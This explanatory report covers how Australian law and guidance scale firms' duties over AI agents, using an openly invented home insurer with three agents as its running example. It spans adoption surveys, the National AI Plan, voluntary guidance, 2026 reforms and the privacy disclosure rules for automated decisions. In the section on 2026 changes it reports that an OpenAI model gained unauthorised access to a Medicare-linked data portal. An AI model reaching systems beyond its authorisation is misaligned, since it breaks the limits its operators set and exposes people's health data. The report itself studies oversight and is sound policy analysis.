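# Governing AI agents in a firm: how oversight, records and liability can scale with autonomy and the sensitivity of decisions

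## What an AI agent is and what it means to scale a firm's duties

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal set by a person by planning, acting through other software, observing the result and repeating. Firms use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and some have begun to let them handle money. A firm that uses agents owes duties to the customers, staff and others affected by them. Some of these duties come from law much older than AI and some from newer rules, while official guidance adds non-binding recommendations. All of these sources share the idea that a firm's duties should grow as an agent acts more independently and as its decisions matter more.

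### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into three parts. The model is the language model itself. The harness is the program that runs the model in a cycle, turning its output into an action, such as a database query, and returning the outcome to the model as new input. The scaffold is further software that connects the model to particular tools and services, or gives it a memory. Under the report's definition, a system without this cycle is not an agent, however capable its model.

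Take a household claim for a burst pipe. The model first produces a plan: check the policy, then the plumber's invoice. The harness runs the policy query and returns the result, which is that the policy covers water damage. The model plans again and requests the invoice, which turns out to have no date. A fixed sequence of steps might break down here. An agent can change course, write to the plumber, wait for the reply and only then issue the payment. Each pass through the cycle is a chance to correct an earlier mistake, and also a chance to build on one. ("Plan" is shorthand. Reid and colleagues use such words for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and make no claim about understanding.)

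The harness can also stop the cycle at chosen points until a person approves the next action. These checkpoints govern the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without approval. A firm can run the same model with every payment held for sign-off or with none held, so it largely chooses the agent's autonomy. It also largely chooses the agent's authority, meaning which systems and data the agent may use and which actions it may take.

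How much of either to grant depends on reliability, which Reid and colleagues distinguish from capability. An agent may complete a task once and fail on the next attempt. It may also fabricate an answer, lose track of a long task or respond differently to a small change of wording. Agents do best at software engineering, because a program can check their output and catch errors quickly. Insurance work is harder to check because no automatic test can settle whether a wall cracked in a storm or had been cracking for years.

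### Answering and acting

A chatbot drafts an email and a person decides whether to send it. Agentic AI connects to a firm's systems and can act without a person approving each step. *Letting AI act for you?*, an article in the Australian trade publication Dynamic Business, takes this distinction from the national cyber security agency. A customer may still lose money by relying on a chatbot's wrong answer, but the error does damage only after someone decides to act on it. When an agent sends a message, pays an invoice or alters a record, any error takes effect without that intervening decision.

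So a firm must decide which accounts the agent may access and how much it may spend. It also needs to know whether anyone can reverse an action and how soon anyone would notice that it was wrong. These issues hardly arise with a system that only answers questions. Altered records pose a particular problem because other staff and software will keep relying on them.

### How many firms use agents

There is no reliable count of businesses using AI agents. The best official figure comes from a telephone survey of 3,500 UK businesses, commissioned by the government's technology department (DSIT) and aimed at private firms with at least five employees. *AI Adoption Research* found that 16% used any AI and that 7% of those users had agentic AI, or about 1% of all the businesses. The figure is old, because the fieldwork ran from February to May 2025 and AI use of all kinds has risen since. The UK's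 statistics office, ONS, found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023.

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Of these, 12% said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and only 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

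Other surveys report very different figures. Deloitte (2026) reported that 69% of Australian organisations now use agentic AI. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives and found 65% (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). *Australia in intermediate phase of agentic AI adoption* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OutSystems, another software vendor, found 96% in a survey of nearly 1,900 IT leaders.

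Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that the term has no standard meaning and that even the leading developers define it differently. OpenAI's definition stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. One executive may count a chatbot that looks up an order number, while another counts only software that completes a whole job. Surveys also differ in what they count as use. Some include firms with a single pilot, while McKinsey's figures cover only agents that have reached the scaling phase.

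Firm size affects estimates of AI adoption at least as much. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note about AI in general, compares two American surveys from late 2025. One found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, and the other found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had. Both can be right, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If only those firms used AI, the adoption rate would be about 1% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by workers. The wording of survey questions also affects the results. When the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and asked instead about any business function, reported use in manufacturing more than doubled. Allen also suspects that senior leaders now feel some pressure to report AI use.

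Australian estimates show the same spread. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at 602 Australian firms in December 2025 and found 59% using some form of AI, on a list that included robotics and machine learning. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, based on nearly 7,000 businesses, put the share at 12%. If so few businesses used AI of any kind that year, Deloitte's 69% for agents is very unlikely to describe Australian business as a whole a few months later. Deloitte's figure and the vendors' figures are better read as describing the organisations surveyed, and the vendors have an obvious interest in a high number.

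The national average is a poor guide to AI use at a large insurer. The Bureau found that 35% of large businesses and 24% of finance and insurance businesses used AI. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, looked closely at a group of the largest. APRA (2026) told the industry that all of them were adopting AI, and that many firms across the industries it supervises were trialling or introducing it in work such as claims triage and loan processing.

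### An invented insurer

The running example from here on is an Australian home insurer. It is invented, and so are its numbers. It has three agents.

| Agent | Weekly work | Actions taken without approval | Most it can pay out alone in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts 6,000 file notes for staff to accept | None | Nothing |
| B | Pays 1,500 refunds of up to A$200 each | 1,500 | A$300,000 |
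| C | Handles 400 home claims: pays 320 of up to A$5,000 each, recommends that staff decline 80 | 320 | A$1,600,000 |

Agents B and C have more autonomy than most of the agents Reid and colleagues heard about in mid-2026, when they consulted insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces. Those firms' customer-facing agents mostly extracted information from documents or answered queries by following a set procedure, within strict limits. The invented insurer is a little ahead of common practice, which makes it useful for seeing where duties would start to have a practical effect.

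Agent C has less autonomy over declining claims than over paying them, although more is at stake for the customer when a claim is declined. It pays most claims without anyone's approval, and the insurer can lose at most A$5,000 on any one payment. It can only recommend that staff decline a claim, but if they follow a wrong recommendation, a household could have to pay for its own roof.

### Developer, deployer and the person affected

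The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The developer is the organisation that built the system, which EU law calls the provider. A firm that builds its own agent can be both. Often several firms share the developer's role, with one training the model, another selling the platform the agent runs on and a third fitting the agent to the customer's systems. Reid and colleagues note that suppliers often send their own engineers into the client's organisation to do that fitting, so the line between developer and deployer can be blurred from the first day.

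The distinction matters because the developer and the insurer control different things. Only the developer can change how the model was trained, while the insurer decides that Agent B may pay A$200 but not A$2,000, and whether anyone reviews the payments afterwards. The insurer may know little about the AI it has bought. APRA found that AI now comes built into ordinary software, and that opaque models and training data limit a firm's ability to assess performance or bias for itself.

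The affected person is whoever bears the consequences, such as the claimant with the burst pipe or an employee whose work an agent scores. That person usually did not choose the agent and may not know it exists. A claimant has a contract with the insurer but usually not with the company that trained the model.

### Obligation and liability

"Duty" can mean either a governance obligation or liability, and the two don't always coincide in practice. A governance obligation is something the firm must do beforehand, whether or not anything goes wrong, such as testing an agent before release or keeping a list of the agents it runs. Liability determines who pays after someone suffers a loss.

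A regulator may step in when a firm neglects its obligations, even if no one is harmed and there is nobody to compensate. APRA has warned of stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, for firms that fail to control AI risks adequately. A firm can also owe money even though it took care. Suppose the insurer tests Agent C carefully, but the agent recommends declining a claim that the policy covers and a staff member agrees. The insurer still owes the money under the policy, though its testing may count in its favour with a regulator.

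Neither kind of duty can rest on the agent. Dismissal and lawsuits deter people but, as Reid and colleagues observe, have no effect on software, so any pressure to take care has to fall on a firm or on a person inside it.

### Why duties might rise, and the case for leaving them alone

The argument for tying a firm's duties to an agent's autonomy is that human approval is a safeguard, and a more autonomous agent acts with less of it. A person who approves each refund can catch some errors before the money leaves. If the agent issues refunds without approval, the firm ought to replace that check, perhaps with a spending limit or closer monitoring. The need is more pressing because an agent works quickly and can repeat an error many times before anyone looks.

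A decision's sensitivity is how much it can affect someone's rights, money, safety or privacy, and how hard it is to undo. Sensitivity is a separate reason to scale a firm's duties, because greater possible harm justifies more effort to prevent it, whoever or whatever makes the decision. A mistaken A$200 refund costs the insurer A$200, but a wrongly declined claim can cost a family far more, and they may never learn that the decision was wrong.

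Either measure alone sorts some cases badly. An agent that renames internal files all night has great autonomy and can do little damage. An agent that merely fetches documents for a human assessor takes part in a very sensitive decision but adds little risk of its own. A rough formula shows why many people want to use both:

expected weekly loss = n × e × (1 − c) × L

Here n is the number of actions, e the share that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a person catches in time, and L the average loss from each error that gets through. More autonomy pushes c towards zero, and more sensitive decisions raise L. Because these effects multiply, a rise in either autonomy or sensitivity matters more when the other is already high.

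Suppose, arbitrarily, that one payment in a hundred is wrong. Agent B would then make 15 bad refunds a week, costing at most A$3,000, and Agent C would make about three bad payments, costing at most A$16,000. If staff checked Agent C's payments before they went out and caught two-thirds of the errors, its maximum would fall to about A$5,300. The formula leaves out harms such as lost privacy, which has no obvious price, and its averages don't show how bad a single week can be. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in one agent's specification reappears in every running copy, so many errors can occur at once. In the worst week, Agent B could misdirect the whole A$300,000.

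Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, already recommends matching oversight to both autonomy and stakes. According to Dynamic Business's summary of the advice, automated monitoring may be enough for low-stakes uses, while high-stakes decisions call for mandatory human review.

A rival view holds that none of this needs a special scale. Under Australian negligence law, courts already consider what a reasonable person would have done, given the likelihood and potential seriousness of the harm and the burden of precautions, which are roughly the terms of the formula. On this view, a court would expect more care over Agent C's payments than over Agent A's notes without anyone assigning either a level, and the standard would keep working as technology changed. Firms would also have no threshold to game, for example by splitting a A$6,000 payment in two. APRA takes a similar approach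 to prudential regulation, calling its framework technology agnostic and expecting risk management in proportion to a firm's size, scale and complexity.

Under a general standard, a firm may learn what reasonable care required only after a court has reviewed the loss. APRA's findings also give some reason to doubt that firms will work this out unaided. It saw a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology", and few firms had put governance into practice, although most accepted that the existing standards applied. This is evidence of weak compliance more than of a bad standard, and APRA responded by spelling out its expectations under the existing framework, while leaving open whether further policy would be needed. The two camps mostly agree that riskier agents call for more care, but they disagree about who should decide which precautions that requires, and whether to decide before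 the agent starts work or after something has gone wrong.

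## What Australia's National AI Plan asks of firms, and the place of human oversight in it

The Australian government has so far mostly left the choice of precautions to firms and the regulators that already supervise them. The main statement of this policy is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (December 2025). The plan has no legal force, and its opening pages include a disclaimer that it doesn't commit the government to any particular course of action. It is useful to firms because it shows where the government expects their duties to come from.

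Much of the Plan concerns data centres, investment and training. Of its nine actions, the most relevant to a firm that uses AI agents are Action 5 on workers, Action 7 on harms and Action 8 on responsible business practice. Human oversight comes up elsewhere.

### Human oversight in public services

The phrase "human oversight" appears twice in the Plan. In Action 2, it is one item in a list of what Australia needs to make better use of its data. Action 6, on public services, opens with the prospect that AI will make government agencies more efficient, given "appropriate human oversight". The Plan does not define "appropriate", and neither passage is about how private firms make decisions about their customers.

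Under Action 6, the government is also working on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in services to the public. As part of this, it wants human decision makers to "remain accountable for key decisions made with the assistance of AI tools". This covers only government services, and the text does not specify which decisions are "key". The word "assistance" suggests an official who decides with help from software, so it is unclear who would be accountable when an agent decides alone.

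The invented insurer makes both kinds of decision. When staff decline a claim on Agent C's recommendation, a person has decided with the assistance of AI. When Agent C pays a claim, nobody has decided on that payment, although somebody decided to let the agent make payments of that kind. Even if the government extended its promise to private firms, the promise would need different wording to cover the 320 claims a week that Agent C pays by itself.

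Federal agencies have since received a more specific document, a June 2026 addendum on agentic AI that includes modes of human oversight for them to use. The addendum is addressed to agencies rather than firms, so a private insurer may borrow from it but has no obligations under it.

### What the Plan has for firms

Action 8 of the Plan says that businesses "need to do their part in adopting AI responsibly", but it mostly encourages them to do so. The government wants AI systems to be transparent, fair and accountable, and wants organisations to document how they built them. It intends to work with industry, unions and others on "voluntary measures and shared guidance". Financial firms also have guidance from APRA and from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services.

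Action 8 also deals with liability. Businesses often say they are unsure who would be liable for harm from AI, and the government worries that this uncertainty slows adoption. It is responding by clarifying how existing workplace, consumer protection, product liability and competition laws apply. This may help the insurer's lawyers, but it doesn't change who bears a loss.

All this rests on the argument in Action 7 that Australia's existing laws are strong and largely technology-neutral. Technology-neutral laws apply whatever tool a firm uses, so a ban on misleading customers covers a letter written by an agent as well as one written by an employee. The Treasury reviewed consumer law and concluded that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of anything else, with only minor points to clarify. Existing regulators stay in charge of their own fields and are to report gaps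 in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, which tests AI systems and advises them. The Plan gives the Institute no power to inspect or fine a firm.

Action 5 is the most demanding part of the Plan for employers. Under it, firms that bring AI into the workplace should consult workers, including on the system's design, and protect their privacy and psychological safety. Firms should also be open about how they use algorithms to manage performance and what data goes into them. This part of the Plan would be the most relevant if the insurer wanted an agent to score its claims staff. However, the wording is mostly "should". Workers and unions "must" have a strong voice in how workplaces adopt AI, but the Plan cannot enforce this, so any binding duty would have to come from workplace law.

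The Plan does say, in one sentence, that every organisation that develops and uses AI "is responsible for identifying and responding to AI harms and upholding best practice". This sounds like a general duty, but the Plan sets no penalty for breaching it and no test of what best practice is.

### No rule on agents and no scale of duties

The Plan doesn't mention AI agents. It also sets no level of autonomy or sensitivity at which a firm must have a person approve an action, test more thoroughly or keep better records. Each federal agency is to have a Chief AI Officer and to track and report its AI use, but the Plan has no equivalent requirement for firms.

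The Plan contains two ideas that could support a scale of duties. Under the OECD definition it uses, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", and the government describes its approach as risk-based and proportionate. But the Plan does not attach heavier duties to more autonomous systems. Under the Plan, Agent A, which only drafts notes, is in the same position as Agent C, which pays claims.

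It may be unfair to expect more of a national strategy. Matching requirements to the stakes of a decision is arguably a job for sector regulators, who know that a wrong insurance decision differs from a wrong film recommendation. But that leaves firms to find the details elsewhere, and Action 8 refers them first to voluntary guidance.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

The National AI Centre released the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* in October 2025. It has a foundations version for organisations at an early stage of adoption and a fuller version for those that build or customise AI systems or put them to higher-risk uses. The fuller version has six "essential practices", and the invented insurer would need all of them.

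| Practice | Some of what a firm should do | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Name the people who answer for each system, with the authority and resources to do so | Put the head of claims in charge of Agent C |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out whom the system could harm and give them a way to challenge it | Let claimants contest a declined claim |
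| Measure and manage risks | Set its own risk tolerance, then sort systems by risk | Rank Agent C above Agent A |
| Share essential information | Keep an AI register and tell people when AI decisions affect them | List all three agents and tell claimants about Agent C |
| Test and monitor | Set acceptance criteria before release and track performance afterwards | Try Agent C on old claims with known outcomes |
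| Maintain human control | Keep people able to oversee the system, intervene and retire it | Train claims staff to recognise Agent C's typical mistakes |

The Guidance calls for human control because an AI system, unlike ordinary software that does what its programmers specified, may interpret an instruction in a way nobody intended. A person should "appropriately" oversee any system for as long as the firm uses it, and know how to override it. Anyone who oversees or uses the system needs training in what it can do, how it fails and when to step in. The firm should also decide in advance what would make it shut the system down and who would be in charge of doing so. Critical work needs a fallback, so the insurer should still be able to pay claims while Agent C is switched off.

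Two further items are marked as work for developers: building in ways for people to control the system and intervene while it runs, and measures such as pausing the system and restricting its access to tools. This division suits an off-the-shelf chatbot better than an agent, because the deployer largely controls an agent's access and approvals. A firm that configures its own agents would do well to treat both items as its own responsibility.

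None of the items under "Maintain human control" requires a person to approve anything beforehand. The insurer could follow them all and still let Agent C pay claims without approval. Dynamic Business reports that the National AI Centre recommends mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions, but that is also advice.

The Guidance comes closer than the Plan to scaling oversight with risk. In one of its examples, a chatbot is low-risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it. The risk grows if it runs day and night without human oversight and takes more complex questions. Autonomy and difficulty both increase in this example, as they do when a firm lets an agent make payments rather than only draft. For higher-risk uses, the Guidance calls for an independent review of the tests, and in some cases regular audits. But the firm decides where "higher-risk"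 begins, so an insurer with a high risk tolerance could put Agent C in the same class as Agent A and still follow the procedure.

The Guidance is voluntary, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) and White & Case's *Australian AI Update* both note. Some of its items refer to binding rules, such as the duty to report certain data breaches. A firm would face no penalty for ignoring the Guidance itself, but it could easily miss a legal duty by doing so.

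### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

Australia had earlier considered binding rules for deployers. The government consulted on AI regulation in mid-2023. By the time it published *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, it was considering mandatory guardrails while working with industry on a voluntary standard. In September 2024 it proposed ten guardrails for high-risk AI. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a web page by an organisation that responded to the proposal, says they would apply to deployers as well as developers, and that a set of principles would define "high-risk".

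The guardrail on human oversight would have required organisations to make human control or intervention possible, so that oversight of a high-risk system was meaningful. The people in charge would have needed to understand the system well enough to oversee it, and to be able to step in where necessary. This is close in substance to the later Guidance, but the guardrail would have been mandatory for firms with high-risk systems. Agent C might have counted as high-risk, since a wrongly declined claim can seriously damage a household's finances, but the government never settled the definition.

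The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, according to a note to members from the Tech Council of Australia. No legislation followed. The Plan, published fourteen months later, does not mention the guardrails and relies on existing law instead. Human control is still advised, but the proposed legal duty on deployers was dropped.

### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the government again proposed legislation, with different targets. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI, with legislation due early in 2027. The office that will design the standards was created on 15 July, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. White & Case call this a significant shift from relying on voluntary instruments and existing frameworks.

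The government's proposed "standards" are narrower than the word suggests. The Prime Minister's release deals with large data centres and the training of AI models, and its requirements concern matters like electricity, water and the use of creative works. The September consultation paper, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), covers the same two subjects. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, puts the threshold for data centres at 30 megawatts and adds that the proposed conditions for training frontier models include incident reporting. An insurer that rents its models from a supplier does not have a data centre of that size or train models.

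The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, released on 20 July, divides five priorities among four ministers. The only one that names agents is to examine options in consumer law for risks such as "agentic commerce". The release doesn't define this term, which usually means agents that shop or deal on a customer's behalf, so it is unclear whether it would cover an agent that pays refunds. The priority could eventually affect firms that sell through agents or to them, but the government has committed only to examining options.

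The government then went further in response to a security incident. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and notify the government rapidly of incidents, or face significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the arrangements for AI cyber breaches, including one to consider requiring AI companies to report when their models misbehave.

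These safeguards probably don't bind a firm that merely deploys an agent. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes them as duties on frontier developers. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* words them slightly more widely, as applying to "companies developing and operating frontier AI models", and adds that the safeguards will form part of the standards legislation. The insurer uses a model that someone else runs, so it probably doesn't operate one. A firm that hosts a powerful model on its own computers has more reason to watch how a bill settles the definition.

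| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it reach a firm that only deploys agents? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI standards | Legislation planned for early 2027 | No, on the scope proposed so far |
| Safeguards for frontier models | Announced, to form part of the standards legislation | Probably not directly, though the firm's supplier may be bound |
| Digital duty of care | Draft bill released, according to Neely | Probably not, since the onus is on AI companies |
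| Further privacy reform | Draft bill released, according to Neely | Yes, if the Privacy Act covers the firm |
| Consumer law and agentic commerce | Government examining options | Possibly |
| AI safety in the workplace | A priority for a forum of government, unions and employers | Possibly, as an employer |
| Framework for automated decisions | In development | No, it is for federal agencies |

Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* explains that the digital duty of care would make companies assess and reduce risks before harm occurs, whereas the present Online Safety Act relies on complaints from users. An advocate of scaled duties would want this kind of advance obligation for agents, but the government has aimed it at the companies that make AI products.

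Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* predicts that, once the standards become law, boards will need assurance that managers can identify where the firm uses AI, assess the risks and show compliance. This may be sensible preparation for a large company, but the Prime Minister's release contains no such requirement for firms that simply use AI. In July, the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making, called the standards a good starting point but said they left a wide range of AI risks to be dealt with.

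The next reform to take effect is in privacy law. From 10 December 2026, firms covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Parliament passed this rule before any of these announcements, and it binds deployers directly.

### Is existing law enough?

Australian commentators disagree about the Plan's reliance on existing law. Selvadurai defends analysing existing law for gaps and then filling them. Johnson objects that technology-neutral rules do not keep up with agents.

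There are good reasons to look first for gaps in existing law. The insurer already answers to a prudential regulator, a conduct regulator and the courts. A general AI statute could duplicate or contradict their rules, and a definition of "agent" written in 2024 might well be useless by now. The Treasury took this approach when it reviewed how consumer law applies to AI products. It found little to fix, which spared businesses and consumers a second set of rules.

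Johnson's objection is strongest where a law assumes that a person is acting. Some rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, but when Agent C pays a claim, nobody may have known about it. Others depend on the injured party to complain, which is hard for a claimant who doesn't know that an agent was involved. And a technology-neutral law rarely requires a firm to be able to pause a system or reconstruct what it did, since no one needed such a rule for a human claims clerk.

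Both sides can cite the government's record. In December 2025 the Plan reported only minor points to clarify in consumer law, but by July 2026 ministers were examining the same law for the risks of agentic commerce. Defenders of gap analysis can say the method worked as intended, since the government noticed a new gap within months. Johnson's side can answer that shops and offices were already using agents, while ministers were still examining options and a long way from having a rule.

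Critics of voluntary oversight also point to Robodebt, an automated scheme that the federal government used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, was treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those on benefits. The person therefore appeared to have hidden income and received a demand for money. Staff had once checked such discrepancies, but under Robodebt recipients largely had to disprove the debts themselves. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

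The scheme had plenty of formal oversight. According to the royal commission that reported in 2023, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. From 2017, tribunal members who reviewed individual debts ruled against the practice, but the department neither appealed nor stopped. Averaging ended only through a Federal Court case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt of this kind was invalid. The critics conclude that people who can see a problem are a weak safeguard if nobody has to act on what they see.

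But Robodebt is awkward evidence for a new AI law, because it used simple arithmetic rather than AI and was unlawful under ordinary social security legislation. The old, technology-neutral rules did work, but they took about three years. Over a similar period Agent C would make about 12,500 recommendations to decline a claim, and a single flaw could affect all of them. Robodebt is best read as support for a narrower demand, that a firm must stop or correct an automated system once it has good reason to think the system is getting decisions wrong, and that somebody outside the firm must be able to make it do so. A legislator could meet that demand with or without an AI statute. The Guidance covers a good part of what the insurer should do internally, but for outside enforcement Agent C's claimants still depend on laws that Parliament wrote with human decision makers in mind.

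## Finding the Australian duties that already bind the firm

The laws that protect those claimants are spread over several statutes and enforced by several regulators, and none of the statutes has a chapter on AI agents. A firm can find its duties by listing the decisions that each agent makes or helps to make, then checking each decision against the laws that apply whatever technology the firm uses.

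### Listing what each agent decides

A list of agents is too coarse for this purpose, because one agent can make several kinds of decision with different legal consequences. An entry such as "Agent C: claims" would not show that Agent C decides both whether to pay a claim and how much. If it pays A$3,000 on a loss of A$4,500, it has in effect declined a third of the claim without anyone's approval.

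| Decision | Agent | Number a week | Who decides | Who could lose by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a file note records | A | 6,000 | Staff, who accept a draft | A customer, if staff later rely on a wrong note |
| Whether to pay a refund of up to A$200 | B | 1,500 paid | The agent | The insurer, or a customer left without a refund |
| Whether to pay a claim of up to A$5,000, and how much | C | 320 paid | The agent | The insurer if it pays too much, the claimant if too little |
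| Whether to decline a claim | C | 80 | Staff, on the agent's recommendation | The claimant |

The list should include things an agent fails to do. If Agent B leaves a refund request unanswered for a month, the customer is no better off than if it had refused. The order in which an agent works can also matter. After a storm, for example, the order in which it opens insurance claims can affect how long each customer waits for a new roof.

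The insurer can then ask some plain questions about each row. Does the decision use information about a person? Is it part of a service that needs a financial licence? Could it treat one group of customers worse than another, or change how staff work? (Consumer law, contract and negligence may also apply once somebody has lost money.)

### Automated decisions and the privacy policy

The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 comes from principles 1.7 to 1.9 of the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act 1988. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, explained them in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). They bind organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller ones. A decision falls under the rule if it meets all three of these conditions:

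1. The firm has arranged for a computer program to make the decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that individual in the process.

The firm's privacy policy must then disclose the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decision it makes alone, and the kinds of decision for which it does something substantially and directly related to the decision.

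According to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines Chapter 1* (2025), the rule applies to every decision made from 10 December, even if the firm set the program up years earlier. It also covers programs too simple to count as AI. The OAIC's example, which Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* quotes, is a formula in an Excel spreadsheet that scores and ranks people calling a domestic violence crisis line.

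The second condition, that the decision has a significant effect, determines whether most decisions are covered. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that significance depends on a decision's potential impact, and that helpful decisions count as well as harmful ones. Principle 1.9 gives examples, including decisions that affect someone's rights under a contract or access to significant services. Refusing or failing to decide can also count. The OAIC published its final guidance on 30 September and announced it in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

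Agent C's work on declined claims therefore very likely meets the condition, since a home insurance policy is a contract and the household may have no other way to pay for repairs. Its payments probably do too, because a payment of A$5,000 significantly affects most people and the agent may pay less than the claimant is owed.

Agent B is harder to classify. A customer may have a contractual right to a refund, but A$200 is a small sum for most people, though not all, and the OAIC has set no dollar threshold. It would be sensible for the insurer to disclose Agent B anyway, since this adds only a sentence to its privacy policy.

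Agent A is usually outside the rule. HopgoodGanim Lawyers note that using AI to summarise a document will not generally trigger it, unless the firm uses the output to make or substantially inform a significant decision. Whether the rule covers Agent A therefore depends on how staff use its notes. If an assessor declines a claim after reading only Agent A's summary of a builder's report, the insurer may have to disclose an automated decision that it did not anticipate when it bought the tool.

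A passage covering Agent C might state that the insurer's software uses policy details, past claims, photographs and invoices, that it alone decides to pay some home claims of up to A$5,000, and that it recommends to staff which claims to decline. The insurer need not publish source code or explain exactly how the agent works. But the OAIC expects the information to be meaningful to an ordinary reader, so "we may use technology to improve our services" would not be enough.

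### When a person makes the final decision

The rule generally still covers decisions on the 80 claims that Agent C recommends declining each week, even though staff make the final decision on all of them.

The words "substantially and directly related" are meant to cover programs that recommend a decision to a person or guide that person towards one. Corrs' *Automated decision making* explains that a program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in the person's decision, and direct if it has a direct connection with that decision. While drafting its guidance, the OAIC consulted on a hypothetical example in which an agency's chatbot summarises candidates' profiles and recommends who is eligible. The agency's staff always make the final decision, but they may follow the recommendation every time.

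HopgoodGanim Lawyers report that, under the September guidance, human involvement does not automatically take a decision outside the rule. They give the example of an AI tool that recommends annual bonuses for a manager to approve. Whether the rule applies depends on how much the person relies on the program's output, whether the person can override it and how closely the program is built into the process.

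Suppose staff accept 78 of Agent C's 80 recommendations in a typical week. This suggests that the recommendation is a key factor, especially if assessors see it first. It doesn't prove that they are careless, since the agent may be right. The insurer would have a better argument for leaving these decisions out if assessors reached their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, though even then, including them would add only one sentence to a web page.

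Human approval changes where the policy lists a decision. The policy should list Agent C's payments among the decisions a program makes alone, and its recommendations among those a program assists. The insurer must make the same kind of disclosure for both.

### What the privacy rule leaves out

The federal duty is light, and the OAIC calls it "less onerous" than a Western Australian law that started in July 2026. Organisations under the Western Australian law must notify people of significant automated decisions, explain how the system works on request and let people ask for human intervention. The federal rule contains none of these requirements. If the insurer turns down a claimant on Agent C's advice, the rule gives the claimant no right to be told personally that the agent was involved, or to have a person review the decision.

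The OAIC answers that disclosure helps people use rights they have elsewhere. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) gives the example of the General Insurance Code of Practice, an industry code that lets customers ask for the information an insurer relied on in handling a claim and request a review of property claims after a catastrophe. These rights are more useful to a claimant who suspects that software was involved. But the claimant must first read the privacy policy, and few people do so when their home has just been damaged.

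Government agencies have a similar duty, and their record is not encouraging. In October 2025 the OAIC checked the published information of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they did so. Other sources suggested that another 9% used automation without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it. The review shows that outsiders can learn little about an organisation's use of automation when it doesn't publish clearly. It doesn't show widespread breaches, because some of the 74% may not automate any decisions.

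### Penalties and the first notices

According to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026), a privacy policy that lacks required content can lead to penalties of up to A$66,000, even if no one has complained or suffered harm. That is a small sum for a large insurer. The Privacy Act reserves its much larger penalties, which can exceed A$50 million for a company, for serious interferences with privacy. Omitting required content from a policy is unlikely to qualify, but an agent's misuse of claimants' data might.

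The OAIC has also begun to use its newer powers. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices (OAIC, 2026). An infringement notice is a fine that a firm can pay without going to court, while a compliance notice requires it to fix a problem. The notices followed a review, begun in January, of about 60 organisations. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026) reports that the OAIC chose the organisations by size and location and paid particular attention to high-risk ones, including some with earlier data breaches. A common fault was a poor explanation of how they collected information in person.

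The first notices cannot have been for leaving out automated decisions, because that duty had not started. They are still a reason for the insurer to finish its privacy policy on time, because the OAIC can find a missing passage by reading a website, which is far easier than investigating how an agent reached a decision.

### What the prudential regulator expects

APRA's letter to industry of 30 April 2026 is more relevant to how the insurer runs its agents. It reports on the late-2025 review of large financial firms and is the most direct official evidence of how such firms control AI, although APRA published no counts.

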